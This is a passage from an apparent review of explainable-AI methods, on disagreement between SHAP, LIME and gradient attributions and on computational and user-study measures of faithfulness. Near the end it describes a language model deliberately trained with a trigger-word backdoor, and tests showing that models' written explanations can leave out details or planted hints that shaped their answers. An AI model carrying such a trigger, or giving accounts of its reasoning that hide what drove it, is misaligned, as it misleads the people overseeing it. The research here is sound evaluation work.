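*Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), Stack Overflow's report on its own survey, states that only 1% of respondents used AI alone and 50% used both AI and Stack Overflow. The company has an interest in that result, and people who still use its site are probably more likely to answer its surveys. The result is compatible with the collapse in new questions, since developers can read old answers without posting.

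The technical faults persist. SHAP's *Release notes* list changes for compatibility with version 3.0 of pandas, the usual Python package for tables, and a fix for missing results when the background dataset is small. They also include a clarification that the shape of TreeExplainer's output varies between models. Any of these issues could cause the kind of error that developers used to post on Stack Overflow.

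Such faults probably take developers less time to fix than they used to, because an AI coding assistant can read an error message, change a package version and try again. But it can't determine which explanation to believe when SHAP and LIME both run and give different ones. If technical faults have become easier to fix, more developers will get far enough to see their explanations conflict.

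## What practitioners do when explanations disagree

A *disagreement* occurs when two explanation methods give different accounts of the same model output. In Roy and colleagues' survey, 36.54% of respondents named disagreement as their worst problem, although it accounted for only 2.11% of the forum questions. Two methods can disagree even when both work as intended, so a disagreement that looks like a bug to a developer may not be one.

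### Why sound methods disagree

Many attribution methods measure a feature's contribution against a reference value called a *baseline*. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, illustrate the effect of this choice with artificial data in which the outcome follows a known formula:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \varepsilon$$

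The last term is random noise. $X_1$ averages 0 and $X_2$ averages 2. Suppose a model has learned the formula perfectly, and a developer wants to explain its output for a case where $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$.

| What the method measures | Score for $X_1$ | Score for $X_2$ | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution compared with a value of zero | 1 | 2 | $X_2$ |
| Contribution compared with the average value | 1 | 0 | $X_1$ |
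| Change in the output per unit of the feature | 1 | 1 | Neither |

Every score in the table is correct, but the rows measure different things. The last row is the *gradient*, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature. The other rows measure how much a feature's current value contributes to the output.

Methods also differ in how large a region around the input they cover. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight popular methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, all approximate the complicated model with a simple one around the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure the approximation's error. For example, a loan model's output might barely change for incomes near 50,000 dollars but rise sharply above 60,000. For an applicant who earns 50,000, a method with a narrow neighbourhood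 would give income almost no weight, while one with a wide neighbourhood would give it a lot.

Their "no free lunch" theorem shows that no explanation is best for every neighbourhood. It uses the quantity

$$d(f,\mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{x} \ell(f, g, x)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of simple models allowed as explanations, and $\ell$ is the error of the simple model $g$ at the point $x$. So $d$ is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model could achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. If the model is linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem sets no limit. Otherwise, someone who asks for the best explanation has to say which neighbourhood it is for.

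Random sampling adds to the disagreement by making repeated runs differ. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's scores for the same input varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) adds that many methods have parameters that strongly affect the explanation, but users may not understand these parameters or even know they exist.

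### What data scientists count as disagreement

The best-known evidence about disagreement between explanations in practice comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and financial companies in the United States for half an hour each. All 25 used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work. Sixteen had more than two years' experience with these methods, and the other nine had about 8 to 12 months.

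Of the 25 respondents, 22 (88%) said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) said they had often found that the explanations disagreed. Most of these respondents habitually compare methods, so the share of practitioners in general who often run into disagreements is probably lower.

The interviewees usually looked at the top five to ten features. Twenty-one thought two explanations disagreed if they had different top features, 19 if a top feature had opposite signs, and 18 if the top features were in a different order. Sixteen also compared particular features, such as salary and credit score, and objected if the explanations ranked them differently.

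Nearly all the practitioners (24) said the scores were not comparable, because LIME's are the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP's are Shapley values. Even so, they expected the rankings to match. One said that the explanations "should agree on what are the most important features". But scores that measure different things can also rank features differently, as they do for $X_1$ and $X_2$.

### Four measures of agreement

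Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into measures. Each one takes the $k$ features with the largest scores in each explanation, ignoring plus and minus signs, and calculates a share of $k$:

- *Feature agreement* is the share of features that appear in both lists.
- *Rank agreement* is the share that appear in both lists at the same position.
- *Sign agreement* is the share that appear in both lists with the same sign.
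- *Signed-rank agreement* is the share that appear in both lists with the same position and sign.

In an invented example with $k = 3$, LIME and SHAP explain a model's loan approval score. "Tenure" is how long the applicant has been in her current job.

| Feature | LIME | SHAP | In both lists | Same position | Same sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1st, +0.40 | 1st, +0.35 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
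| Debt | 3rd, −0.10 | 2nd, −0.30 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Age | 2nd, −0.25 | Not in top three | No | No | No |
| Tenure | Not in top three | 3rd, +0.12 | No | No | No |

Feature agreement is 2/3, rank agreement is 1/3, sign agreement is 2/3 and signed-rank agreement is 1/3. The results depend heavily on $k$. With $k = 1$, all four would be 1, because both methods rank income first and give it a positive sign.

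Two further measures cover any set of features the user chooses: the correlation between the two rankings, and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. None of the six measures shows which explanation is right, and even two explanations that agree completely can both be wrong.

### How much the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using a collection of news articles, a collection of photographs and two tables of data. One table, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label for their risk of reoffending. The other, German Credit, has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants.

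On COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, possibly because it has more features, which can be ordered in more ways. Disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than that for logistic regression, a simple model whose weights people can read directly.

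The measures are hard to compare across datasets because the agreement expected by chance varies. For COMPAS, the researchers mainly used the top five of seven features. Two random lists of five would share 71% of their features on average and always at least 60%, so high feature agreement on COMPAS means little.

For the news articles, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs. The researchers describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features, which overstates the problem. If two lists of 11 words shared ten words in the same order, but one list began with a word missing from the other and the other ended with a word missing from the first, their feature agreement would be 10/11 and their rank agreement would be zero.

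For photographs, agreement depended on whether the methods scored patches of an image or individual pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored patches, and had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank agreement of 0.85. The correlation between the pixel rankings from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two of the gradient-based methods, was only 0.001.

Random sampling explains little of the disagreement on COMPAS, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, and with only seven features they could calculate the Shapley values exactly. The results for the gradient-based methods suggest instead that methods disagree when they measure different things. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients around the input, both measure sensitivity, and they agreed strongly with each other. Gradient × Input, which multiplies each gradient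 by the feature's value, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on the way from a baseline to the input, both measure contributions, and they also agreed strongly. Pairs that mixed the two groups disagreed strongly.

Later studies confirm that explanations disagree but provide less evidence on how often practitioners notice. Koenen and Wright reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) found no pair of methods that consistently disagreed strongly across all tasks and measures, so developers can't avoid the problem by ruling out one particular pair.

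An older paper, *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?* (Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues, 2021), compared six tools' rankings for whole models instead of single outputs. It covered 82 models trained on 41 datasets. For one model of a breast cancer dataset, which the researchers picked at random as an illustration, the correlations between the tools' rankings were close to zero.

Recent papers such as *XALIGN* (2026) still cite Krishna and colleagues' interviews as evidence that explanations often disagree in practitioners' work. These citations add no new evidence about practitioners, but Roy and colleagues' survey does.

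### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues then ran an online study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from three companies. Twenty had used explanation methods in their work. Each participant saw five pairs of charts, and each pair explained the same neural network's prediction that a COMPAS defendant was at high risk of reoffending. The researchers told participants to assume the prediction was correct.

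Participants said the two charts completely agreed in 4% of cases, mostly agreed in 28%, mostly disagreed in 50% and completely disagreed in 18%. For each pair of methods, the researchers had chosen the defendant for whom the two rankings were most alike, so typical cases would probably have shown more disagreement.

When participants saw any disagreement, they could choose either explanation or answer "it depends", which they did in 38% of cases. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

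| Reason for the choice | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The method has a better theory or a newer paper | 33% | Integrated Gradients is "more rigorous" |
| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% | Prior convictions ought to matter |
| LIME and SHAP suit data in tables | 23% | "I use LIME for structured data" |

Of the reasons people gave for choosing Kernel SHAP, 36% were that it suits tabular data and 25% were that it was familiar. Suitability for tabular data is a weak reason to prefer it, because LIME also suits such data and gradient-based methods work on neural networks trained on it.

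Relying on intuition is riskier because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. One participant noticed that Gradient × Input gave weight only to age and race, and suggested that the data might be biased. Someone who rejected that explanation because race should not matter could overlook a model that does use race.

A better theory can be a good reason to choose one explanation method over another if the method's guarantees match what the developer wants to know. One participant who answered "it depends" wrote that "the two methods have different interpretations" and that the choice depended on whether the comparison with a baseline mattered.

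The study's design also encouraged shortcuts. Participants couldn't query the model or run another test, and were told in the instructions that they didn't need to understand the methods beyond one-line descriptions. The study is therefore good evidence of which explanations people favour at first sight, but weaker evidence of what they do when they can investigate the model.

The researchers also asked the 20 experienced participants about their own work. One declined to answer because they were not a practitioner. Of the other 19, 14 (74%) said they saw disagreements between explanations at work. Three of the five who didn't see them said they had not really paid attention to the issue.

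Of those 14 practitioners, seven resolved disagreements using personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method that was easiest to run, had the newest paper or came in a well-documented package. Five had no way of resolving disagreements, and one of them hoped that researchers "can provide some guidance". Only two mentioned measuring faithfulness.

The paper's prominent claim that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules or no solution rests on 12 of 14 people. With so small a sample, the true rate among similar practitioners could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. In the 2024 published version, the researchers call the rules "ad hoc", which is fairer to people who chose a well-documented package.

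### Whether disagreement discredits explanations

Sceptics take disagreement as a sign that the explanations are unreliable. They argue that if two methods contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, and practitioners usually can't tell which. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues more broadly that current methods lack evidence that their explanations are correct, because the field has never agreed on a concrete problem to solve. It also argues that these methods don't serve end users, developers or auditors well.

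Other researchers reply that the methods answer different questions, and that the problem is a failure to specify which question is being asked. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually "ill-posed". Koenen and Wright likewise conclude that methods disagree mainly because they measure effects differently, and much less because they differ in quality. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, gives this view a philosophical basis by distinguishing several types of explanation, each with its own standards. For example, an explanation that exposes a model's inner mechanisms has a different purpose from one that makes an output understandable.

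Two methods can even give a feature opposite signs and both be right. One of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees had seen one method count a bankruptcy towards a loan refusal and another count it against refusal, and concluded that only one explanation could be trusted. But in the two-feature loan model from the discussion of SHAP, income lowered the predicted risk by 0.10 on its own and raised it by 0.10 once the debt was known. A method that uses income alone and one that holds the debt fixed would therefore correctly give income opposite signs.

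The reply works only if each explanation correctly answers its own question. When two runs of LIME differ because of sampling, the question is the same and the explanation is unreliable. It can also be hard to tell what caused a disagreement. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* compared how LIME and SHAP respond when a developer sorts a number such as age into bins. LIME seemed to respond less, but the researchers could not determine whether the cause was a difference in what LIME measures, the way it fits its linear model, or random noise hiding the effect.

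The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether the methods still disagree when they answer the same question. The pattern among gradient-based methods supports the view that much of the disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. The sceptics have a much stronger case if two methods still conflict after a developer has matched their baselines and neighbourhoods and used enough samples.

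Suppose a developer has the LIME and SHAP charts from the loan example and wants to know whether age affects the score. A sceptic would advise her not to act on either chart. She could instead change only the applicant's age and see whether the score changes, or replace the model with one she can interpret directly.

Someone who thinks the methods answer different questions would advise a practitioner to write down her question before choosing a chart. SHAP with an average baseline suits the question of why an applicant's score differs from the average. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood is closer to the question of how the score would change if the applicant were slightly older or younger. If the score falls steeply with age but the applicant is close to the average age, LIME can correctly give age a large attribution while SHAP correctly gives it a small one.

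On either view, she should run each method several times before interpreting the difference.

### Proposed remedies

One proposal is to combine the explanations, for instance by averaging them. This can reduce random noise, but if the methods measure different things, the average may not measure any of them. Averaging several runs of one method avoids that problem, but in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), averaging LIME explanations over different random seeds did not completely remove their mismatch with patterns in the data.

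In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) propose training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, and letting the developer choose how much agreement to require. Bove and colleagues find this paradoxical because explanations are supposed to provide insight into the model, but here the developer changes the model to suit the explanations. A developer who must explain every decision might still accept such a model if it predicts well, but she would have to check that the explanations had become more faithful as well as more similar.

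A less drastic approach is to divide the data. *GRANITE* (2026) presents a method for finding regions of the data in which explanations agree. This should help with a model like Amoukou and Brunel's, which uses different features depending on a switch, because a developer could explain each setting separately. Some disagreements will remain, because methods can also conflict when features are related, even if the model treats each one separately. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) explores a similar idea for models that summarise texts, by explaining segments of a text instead of the whole.

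Other researchers would leave the disagreement visible. *XALIGN* treats it as a source of insight into the model and supports tools that help people compare explanations. Bove and colleagues cite work that starts a model audit from disagreement, because it can indicate that the model is not robust. *Explanation for Whom?* (2026) proposes keeping a record of each decision that answers several legitimate questions separately, labels each answer, and shows where the answers differ. A refused applicant and a developer could then each find the answer to their own question.

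Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report the choices behind an attribution, such as the baseline, the neighbourhood and what it means for a feature to be absent. Reporting these choices takes little effort and would let readers see when two charts measure different things. Readers would still need a separate test to tell whether either chart is faithful. Klein and colleagues found that such tests can also conflict, with different quality metrics ranking the same methods differently.

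Disclosure also matters because a company may benefit when explanations disagree. Bove and colleagues warn that a dishonest practitioner could run several methods and publish whichever explanation makes an unfair decision look reasonable. In the loan example, a bank that wanted to hide the effect of age could show the applicant SHAP's top three features and leave out LIME's. Requiring the bank to choose its method and settings before seeing any explanations would make this much harder, while a checklist completed afterwards wouldn't prevent it.

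## Measuring explanation quality by computation

When SHAP and LIME give different explanations of the same output, a developer can compare each one with the model's behaviour without asking for anyone's opinion. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 such metrics. Only 35.3% of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents used one. Most of the metrics are variations on a few basic tests.

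### Removing features

The *deletion* test scores an explanation that ranks the features of a model's input. The tester removes the features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is faithful, the output should fall quickly. The score is the average of the recorded outputs, so a lower score is better.

Suppose a model's output is 0.90, and removing features A, B and C lowers it by 0.40, 0.20 and 0.20, whatever the order.

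| Order of removal | After one | After two | After three | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C, B, A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

By this test, the first ranking is more faithful because its mean is lower. The test uses only the order of the features, so an explanation that greatly exaggerated A's importance would also score 0.30. The *insertion* test works in reverse. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes starting with all features removed and putting the most important ones back first, so a higher score is better.

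Most models can't accept an input with a feature missing, so the tester has to substitute another value. For example, if a loan applicant is 58 and has spent 30 years in her current job, replacing her age with the dataset's average of 38 gives the model an applicant who started that job at eight. The training data contained nobody like that, so a change in the output may reflect the odd combination rather than the importance of age. Researchers call such an input *out of distribution*.

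The choice of replacement value can also determine which explanation method scores best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, scored more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier and found that their deletion rankings changed with the replacement. They proved that this can happen even with a linear model. For example, if a model's output is $3X_1 + X_2$, with $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = 5$, replacing $X_1$ with zero lowers the output by 3 and replacing $X_2$ with zero lowers it by 5, so a good ranking puts $X_2$ first. But the same noise changes the output three times as much when added to $X_1$ as when added to $X_2$, so a good ranking under noise puts $X_1$ first. Methods that measure contributions therefore do best with zeros, and methods that measure sensitivity do best with noise. A developer who uses the deletion test to choose between two such methods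 still has to decide which replacement to use.

Insertion rankings were steadier, but about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the image realistic.

### Retraining the model

One test, ROAR, deals with unfamiliar inputs by training a model on them, so it requires the whole dataset and the training procedure.

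1. The tester computes an explanation for every example.
2. She replaces the highest-ranked features in each one, say the top 30%.
3. She trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy on test data altered in the same way.

A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. The new model was trained on altered inputs, so their unfamiliarity should no longer explain the fall.

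But the test needs a new training run for every explanation method and every share of features removed. It also tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. For example, if the original model relied on one of the two education features in the census data, a retrained model could use the other and lose little accuracy, even though the explanation was right.

Another problem, according to *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026), is that the shape of the deleted area can leak information about the class. If an explanation method marks the wheels in every photograph of a bicycle, deleting them leaves two round holes, from which a retrained model can recognise a bicycle. A later test, ROAD, avoids retraining. According to *Smaller is Better* (2025), it fills the gaps with noisy estimates and tracks the original model's accuracy as more features are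 removed. This takes much less computation, but the result again depends on how realistic the filling is.

Even with these refinements, different metrics still produce different rankings of explanation methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports such differences among ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that scored higher than leading methods on existing metrics.

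### Randomising the model and changing the input

*Model randomisation* tests whether an explanation method depends on what a trained model has learned. The tester replaces the model's learned numbers with random ones, usually in stages, explains the same input again, and measures how similar the old and new explanations are. They should differ, because the randomised model has lost what it learned. Picard and colleagues recount that this check exposed methods whose heatmaps depended on the image and not on the model. The test catches only gross failures, however, since an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong both times.

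In a *stability* test, the tester makes several copies of an input with very small changes, generates an explanation for each, and measures how much the explanations differ. Smaller differences count as better. However, a useless explanation can be perfectly stable, and stability can even be a fault. If a model refuses loans to all applicants with incomes below 30,000 dollars, a faithful explanation may have to change sharply when an applicant's income crosses that threshold.

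*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a software package for testing explanations, also scores random numbers as if they were an explanation. If a metric gives them about the same score as a real explanation, either the metric or the explanation is useless.

### Tasks with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a task for which they know the correct explanation, then measuring an explanation method's error on it. *XAI-Units* uses small neural networks whose weights were set by hand, so what they compute is known. One network imitates a medical model in which a normal temperature lowers the predicted risk unless the patient has just taken a fever-reducing drug. Another outputs "true" only if every input is true.

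The table shows the mean squared error on four of the tasks. Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP are two ways of estimating SHAP values.

| Method | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
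| Gradient × Input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |

Every method handled the weighted sum, but none did best on all the others. Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP estimate the same values, so the gap between them probably comes from estimation error. A developer could reduce it by drawing more samples, which wouldn't help if the gap came from the definition.

The researchers also trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. For the version that did this most reliably, a method that removes words and observes the output gave the trigger word all the credit for the response. Shapley value sampling gave it 67%, LIME 37% and Kernel SHAP 14%. The sampling method took about ten times as long as the others, so the researchers tested it on 100 prompts instead of 1,000.

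The tests also exposed a software fault. DeepLIFT, a method for explaining neural networks, had an average error of 62.9 on a task where the error should have been close to zero. The researchers traced this to Captum, a popular explanation package, which applied a normalising step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. A developer looking at a single chart would have been unlikely to notice the fault.

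Even when explanations are scored against a known correct answer, the scores depend on how researchers define feature importance. For their test on tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network on three features and defined each feature's true importance as the change in output when its value drops by one hundredth of its range. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, the plain gradient scored 0.98, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. But a gradient measures almost exactly this change, while the researchers had set up SHAP and LIME to compare each feature with zero. The lower scores therefore show that SHAP and LIME measured something different, and are not evidence that they measured it badly.

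Their test on time series is harder to excuse in this way. The researchers turned the outlines of birds into curves with up to 1,251 points and took the effect of removing a whole part, such as a wing, as the ground truth. Kernel SHAP, which treated every point as a separate feature although neighbouring points are closely related, scored 0.007. LIME scored 0.44, and RISE, which hides whole stretches of the curve, scored 0.52.

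*EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations on images with Tetris-like shapes hidden in a noisy background, and counts only the pixels of the shapes as important. It reports that popular methods often struggle to beat random explanations and can do worse than edge-detection software. However, a model may use background pixels to correct for lighting. These pixels carry no information about the shape, but an explanation that includes them is faithful to the model. *EXACT* counts including them as an error, so its scores are better evidence of whether explanations find the informative part of the data than of whether they describe the model.

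### Why metrics conflict

The most extensive evidence that metrics conflict comes from LATEC, a benchmark that Klein and colleagues published in 2024. They applied 17 explanation methods to models trained on images, 3D scans and point clouds, which describe a surface as a set of points in space. They scored the explanations with 20 metrics, 11 of which measure faithfulness, producing 378,000 scores.

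Occlusion covers part of the input and records how the output changes. On images, it ranked second of the 17 methods on one faithfulness metric and sixteenth on another. For occlusion and three other methods, the metrics agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. They usually agreed about Kernel SHAP. Someone promoting a new method can therefore often find a metric that ranks it highly. Klein and colleagues recommend using many metrics and reporting how far their rankings differ. This makes selective reporting harder, but an average rank is difficult to interpret if the metrics measure different things.

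*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three common metrics can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Sufficiency* measures how much the output falls when only the highlighted features remain, and a small fall is good. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much it falls when the highlighted features are removed, and a large fall is good.

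A made-up loan model shows how they conflict. It gives 0.60 to anyone with a high income or large savings, and adds 0.30 for a clean payment record. An applicant with all three gets 0.90. One explanation highlights her income and another her payment record.

| Highlighted feature | Output with only this feature | Fall (sufficiency) | Output without this feature | Fall (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
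| Income | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Payment record | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The two metrics rank income and the payment record differently, and both rankings are correct. Income scores higher on sufficiency because it accounts for most of the output by itself. The payment record scores higher on comprehensiveness because the applicant's savings make up for a missing income, but nothing makes up for a missing payment record.

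The third metric, *infidelity*, uses the size of each attribution as well as the order:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top} I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input, $I$ is a random change to $x$, and $\phi$ is the list of attributions. The first term is the change in output predicted from the attributions, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so lower is better.

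Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the term "faithfulness" doesn't specify which comparisons to make, what counts as a good response or how to combine the results. They want testers to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. In the United States, for example, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its principal reasons, and the purpose of that law can narrow what a test should measure. They also quote more pessimistic researchers, who conclude that some metrics are too unreliable for real use. Both views can be right about different metrics, since some may measure something other than what a developer wants to know and others may measure nothing well.

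*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods with 17 metrics on models that read documents. The monotonicity metric gave a score of zero most of the time because the slightest noise was enough to fail an explanation. Infidelity gave nearly all the methods the same score. Several other faithfulness metrics ranked the methods similarly, but many differences between methods were too small to be statistically significant.

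Occlusion was the best method overall in *DocXEval*. This result may be partly circular, because occlusion removes pieces of the input and measures how the output changes, as many faithfulness tests do. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) objects more generally that some metrics are too similar to the explainers they assess. Sarpong and Commey give a clearer case, a test of whether the attributions add up to the difference between two outputs. Methods designed to add up in this way pass automatically.

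### How SHAP and LIME score

Most practitioners in the surveys use SHAP, LIME or similar attribution methods, so the results for these methods matter most to them. In LATEC, LIME and Kernel SHAP had the two worst average ranks for faithfulness on images. On point clouds, LIME narrowly had the best average rank of 14 methods, and Kernel SHAP was fifth. On images, both methods depend on how the software divides the picture into patches, and tuning this division takes a long time. Klein and colleagues advise against using them for complex data with very many features.

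They recommend starting with Expected Gradients, a relative of SHAP for neural networks, and describe it as consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and stability. However, its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was only 8.0 out of 14.

SHAP does better on tabular data, where practitioners often use it. Sithakoul and colleagues compared methods on about 50 tabular datasets. For neural networks, on each of four faithfulness metrics, Shapley value sampling ranked first for at least 59% of the datasets, and no other method ranked first for more than 12%. LIME usually gave the simplest explanations because it can leave out most features.

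Two other studies measured faithfulness on tabular data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) covers house prices and wine quality, and *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) covers models that detect attacks on computer networks. The scores below are correlations between a feature's attribution and the change in the model's output when the tester alters that feature. A perfect score is 1, and random attributions score about 0.

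| Data | Source | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond prices, neural network | Sithakoul and colleagues | 0.88 (sampling), 0.77 (Kernel SHAP) | 0.73 |
| House prices | *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Wine quality | *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Network attacks, neural networks | *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* | 0.63 | 0.28 |
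| The same, with a different neighbourhood | *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* | 0.62 | −0.07 |

The studies calculated their correlations differently, so only scores in the same row are directly comparable. SHAP and LIME nearly always beat random attributions, and neither consistently beat the other. Both did much worse on wine quality, where the 11 chemical features are correlated. LIME's fall from 0.28 to −0.07 is the most worrying result for a practitioner who relies on default settings. Constructing the neighbourhood differently removed any sign of faithfulness, while SHAP's score hardly changed.

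SHAP's good results on tabular data don't carry over to the inside of a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) covers 116 internal features that researchers could strengthen or weaken directly. SHAP's importance scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects and did not reliably indicate their direction.

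Some tests can't distinguish between explanation methods. In *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of image models, the scores on one common faithfulness metric were all close to zero. The paper attributes this to noise in the metric, so the scores are not good evidence that every explanation was unfaithful.

### Testing written explanations

To test a language model's written explanation, testers change something in the input, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions what they changed. They use this method because a written explanation has no ranked list of features to delete.

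*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation reflects the details that affected its answer. One question describes two women on a conference panel and asks the model who knew her material. One woman uses a wheelchair and is taking notes, while the other has blonde hair and is answering questions confidently. If removing the wheelchair changes the answer, but the explanation mentions only the confident answers, the explanation has left out a detail that affected the answer. Testers repeat this for each detail and calculate the correlation between the details' actual effects and the effects the explanation implies. Eliminating these hidden influences, as the paper proposes, raised the correlation.

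In another test, the tester plants a hint in the question and checks whether the explanation mentions it. The tester can also check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations often helped.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to models that answer questions about pictures. Software removes an object from the picture, and a second language model checks whether the explanation mentioned that object. The researchers audited 141 examples by hand. The edit and its description were correct in 87.9% of them, and the second model's check was correct in 92.2%. If the errors are independent, both steps worked in about 81% of cases. That is accurate enough to compare models over many pictures, but too unreliable to judge a single explanation.

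The choice of metric matters here too. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two pass-or-fail metrics on explanations that four language models wrote for a set of common-sense questions. The metrics disagreed on 48% of the explanations on average, and on 36% to 54% depending on the model. That average is close to the 50% disagreement expected from two fair coin flips. Calling a language model's explanations "faithful" therefore means little without naming the test used.

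### What a good score means

A good score means that an explanation agrees with the model under one definition of faithfulness and one choice of replacement values or neighbourhood. A good comprehensiveness score is useful evidence for a developer who wants to know what would happen without a feature, but weaker evidence if she wants to know which features would have been enough by themselves. Most published scores are also averages over many inputs, so a method with a good average can still give a badly wrong explanation of a single decision, such as a loan refusal she is investigating.

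A good score also doesn't establish that anyone can use the explanation. Most of the data scientists missed the false ages in the census data even with a faithful chart. Some metrics are meant to measure how easy an explanation is to understand, but they do it by counting. In LATEC, these metrics treated every pixel separately, so they rated heatmaps that highlight one compact region as more complex than maps with a few scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues thought the compact heatmaps looked simpler, and recommended developing new metrics or going back to studies with people.

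## Measuring explanation quality by what people do with explanations

To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to give it to them and measure what they do with it. But only 11% of the conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues collected included a user study. These studies mostly follow one of three designs, and each design needs a particular comparison group to make its results meaningful.

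### Three experimental designs

In a *prediction* experiment, participants try to predict the model's output. They might study some loan applications with the model's decisions and SHAP charts, then predict its decisions on new applications. The comparison group studies the same applications and decisions without the charts. A high score means little without this group, because anyone can guess that a model will refuse an unemployed applicant with large debts. The new applications must also come without charts, because SHAP credits add up to the model's output and participants could use them to work out the decision.

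Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, object that testing whether people can predict a model's decisions doesn't measure the practical effect of an explanation. A loan officer who can predict every decision may still not know which ones are wrong.

In a *decision* experiment, participants do a task, such as deciding which loans to grant, with the help of a model's output and an explanation. The comparison group sees the output without the explanation. Comparing participants with unaided people instead measures the combined benefit of the output and the explanation, which can be very different from the benefit of the explanation alone. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled the results of 33 studies. People with a model's output and an explanation did better than unaided people by 0.52 standard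 deviations, but better than people with the output alone by only 0.09. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, these differences would be about 8 points and 1 point.

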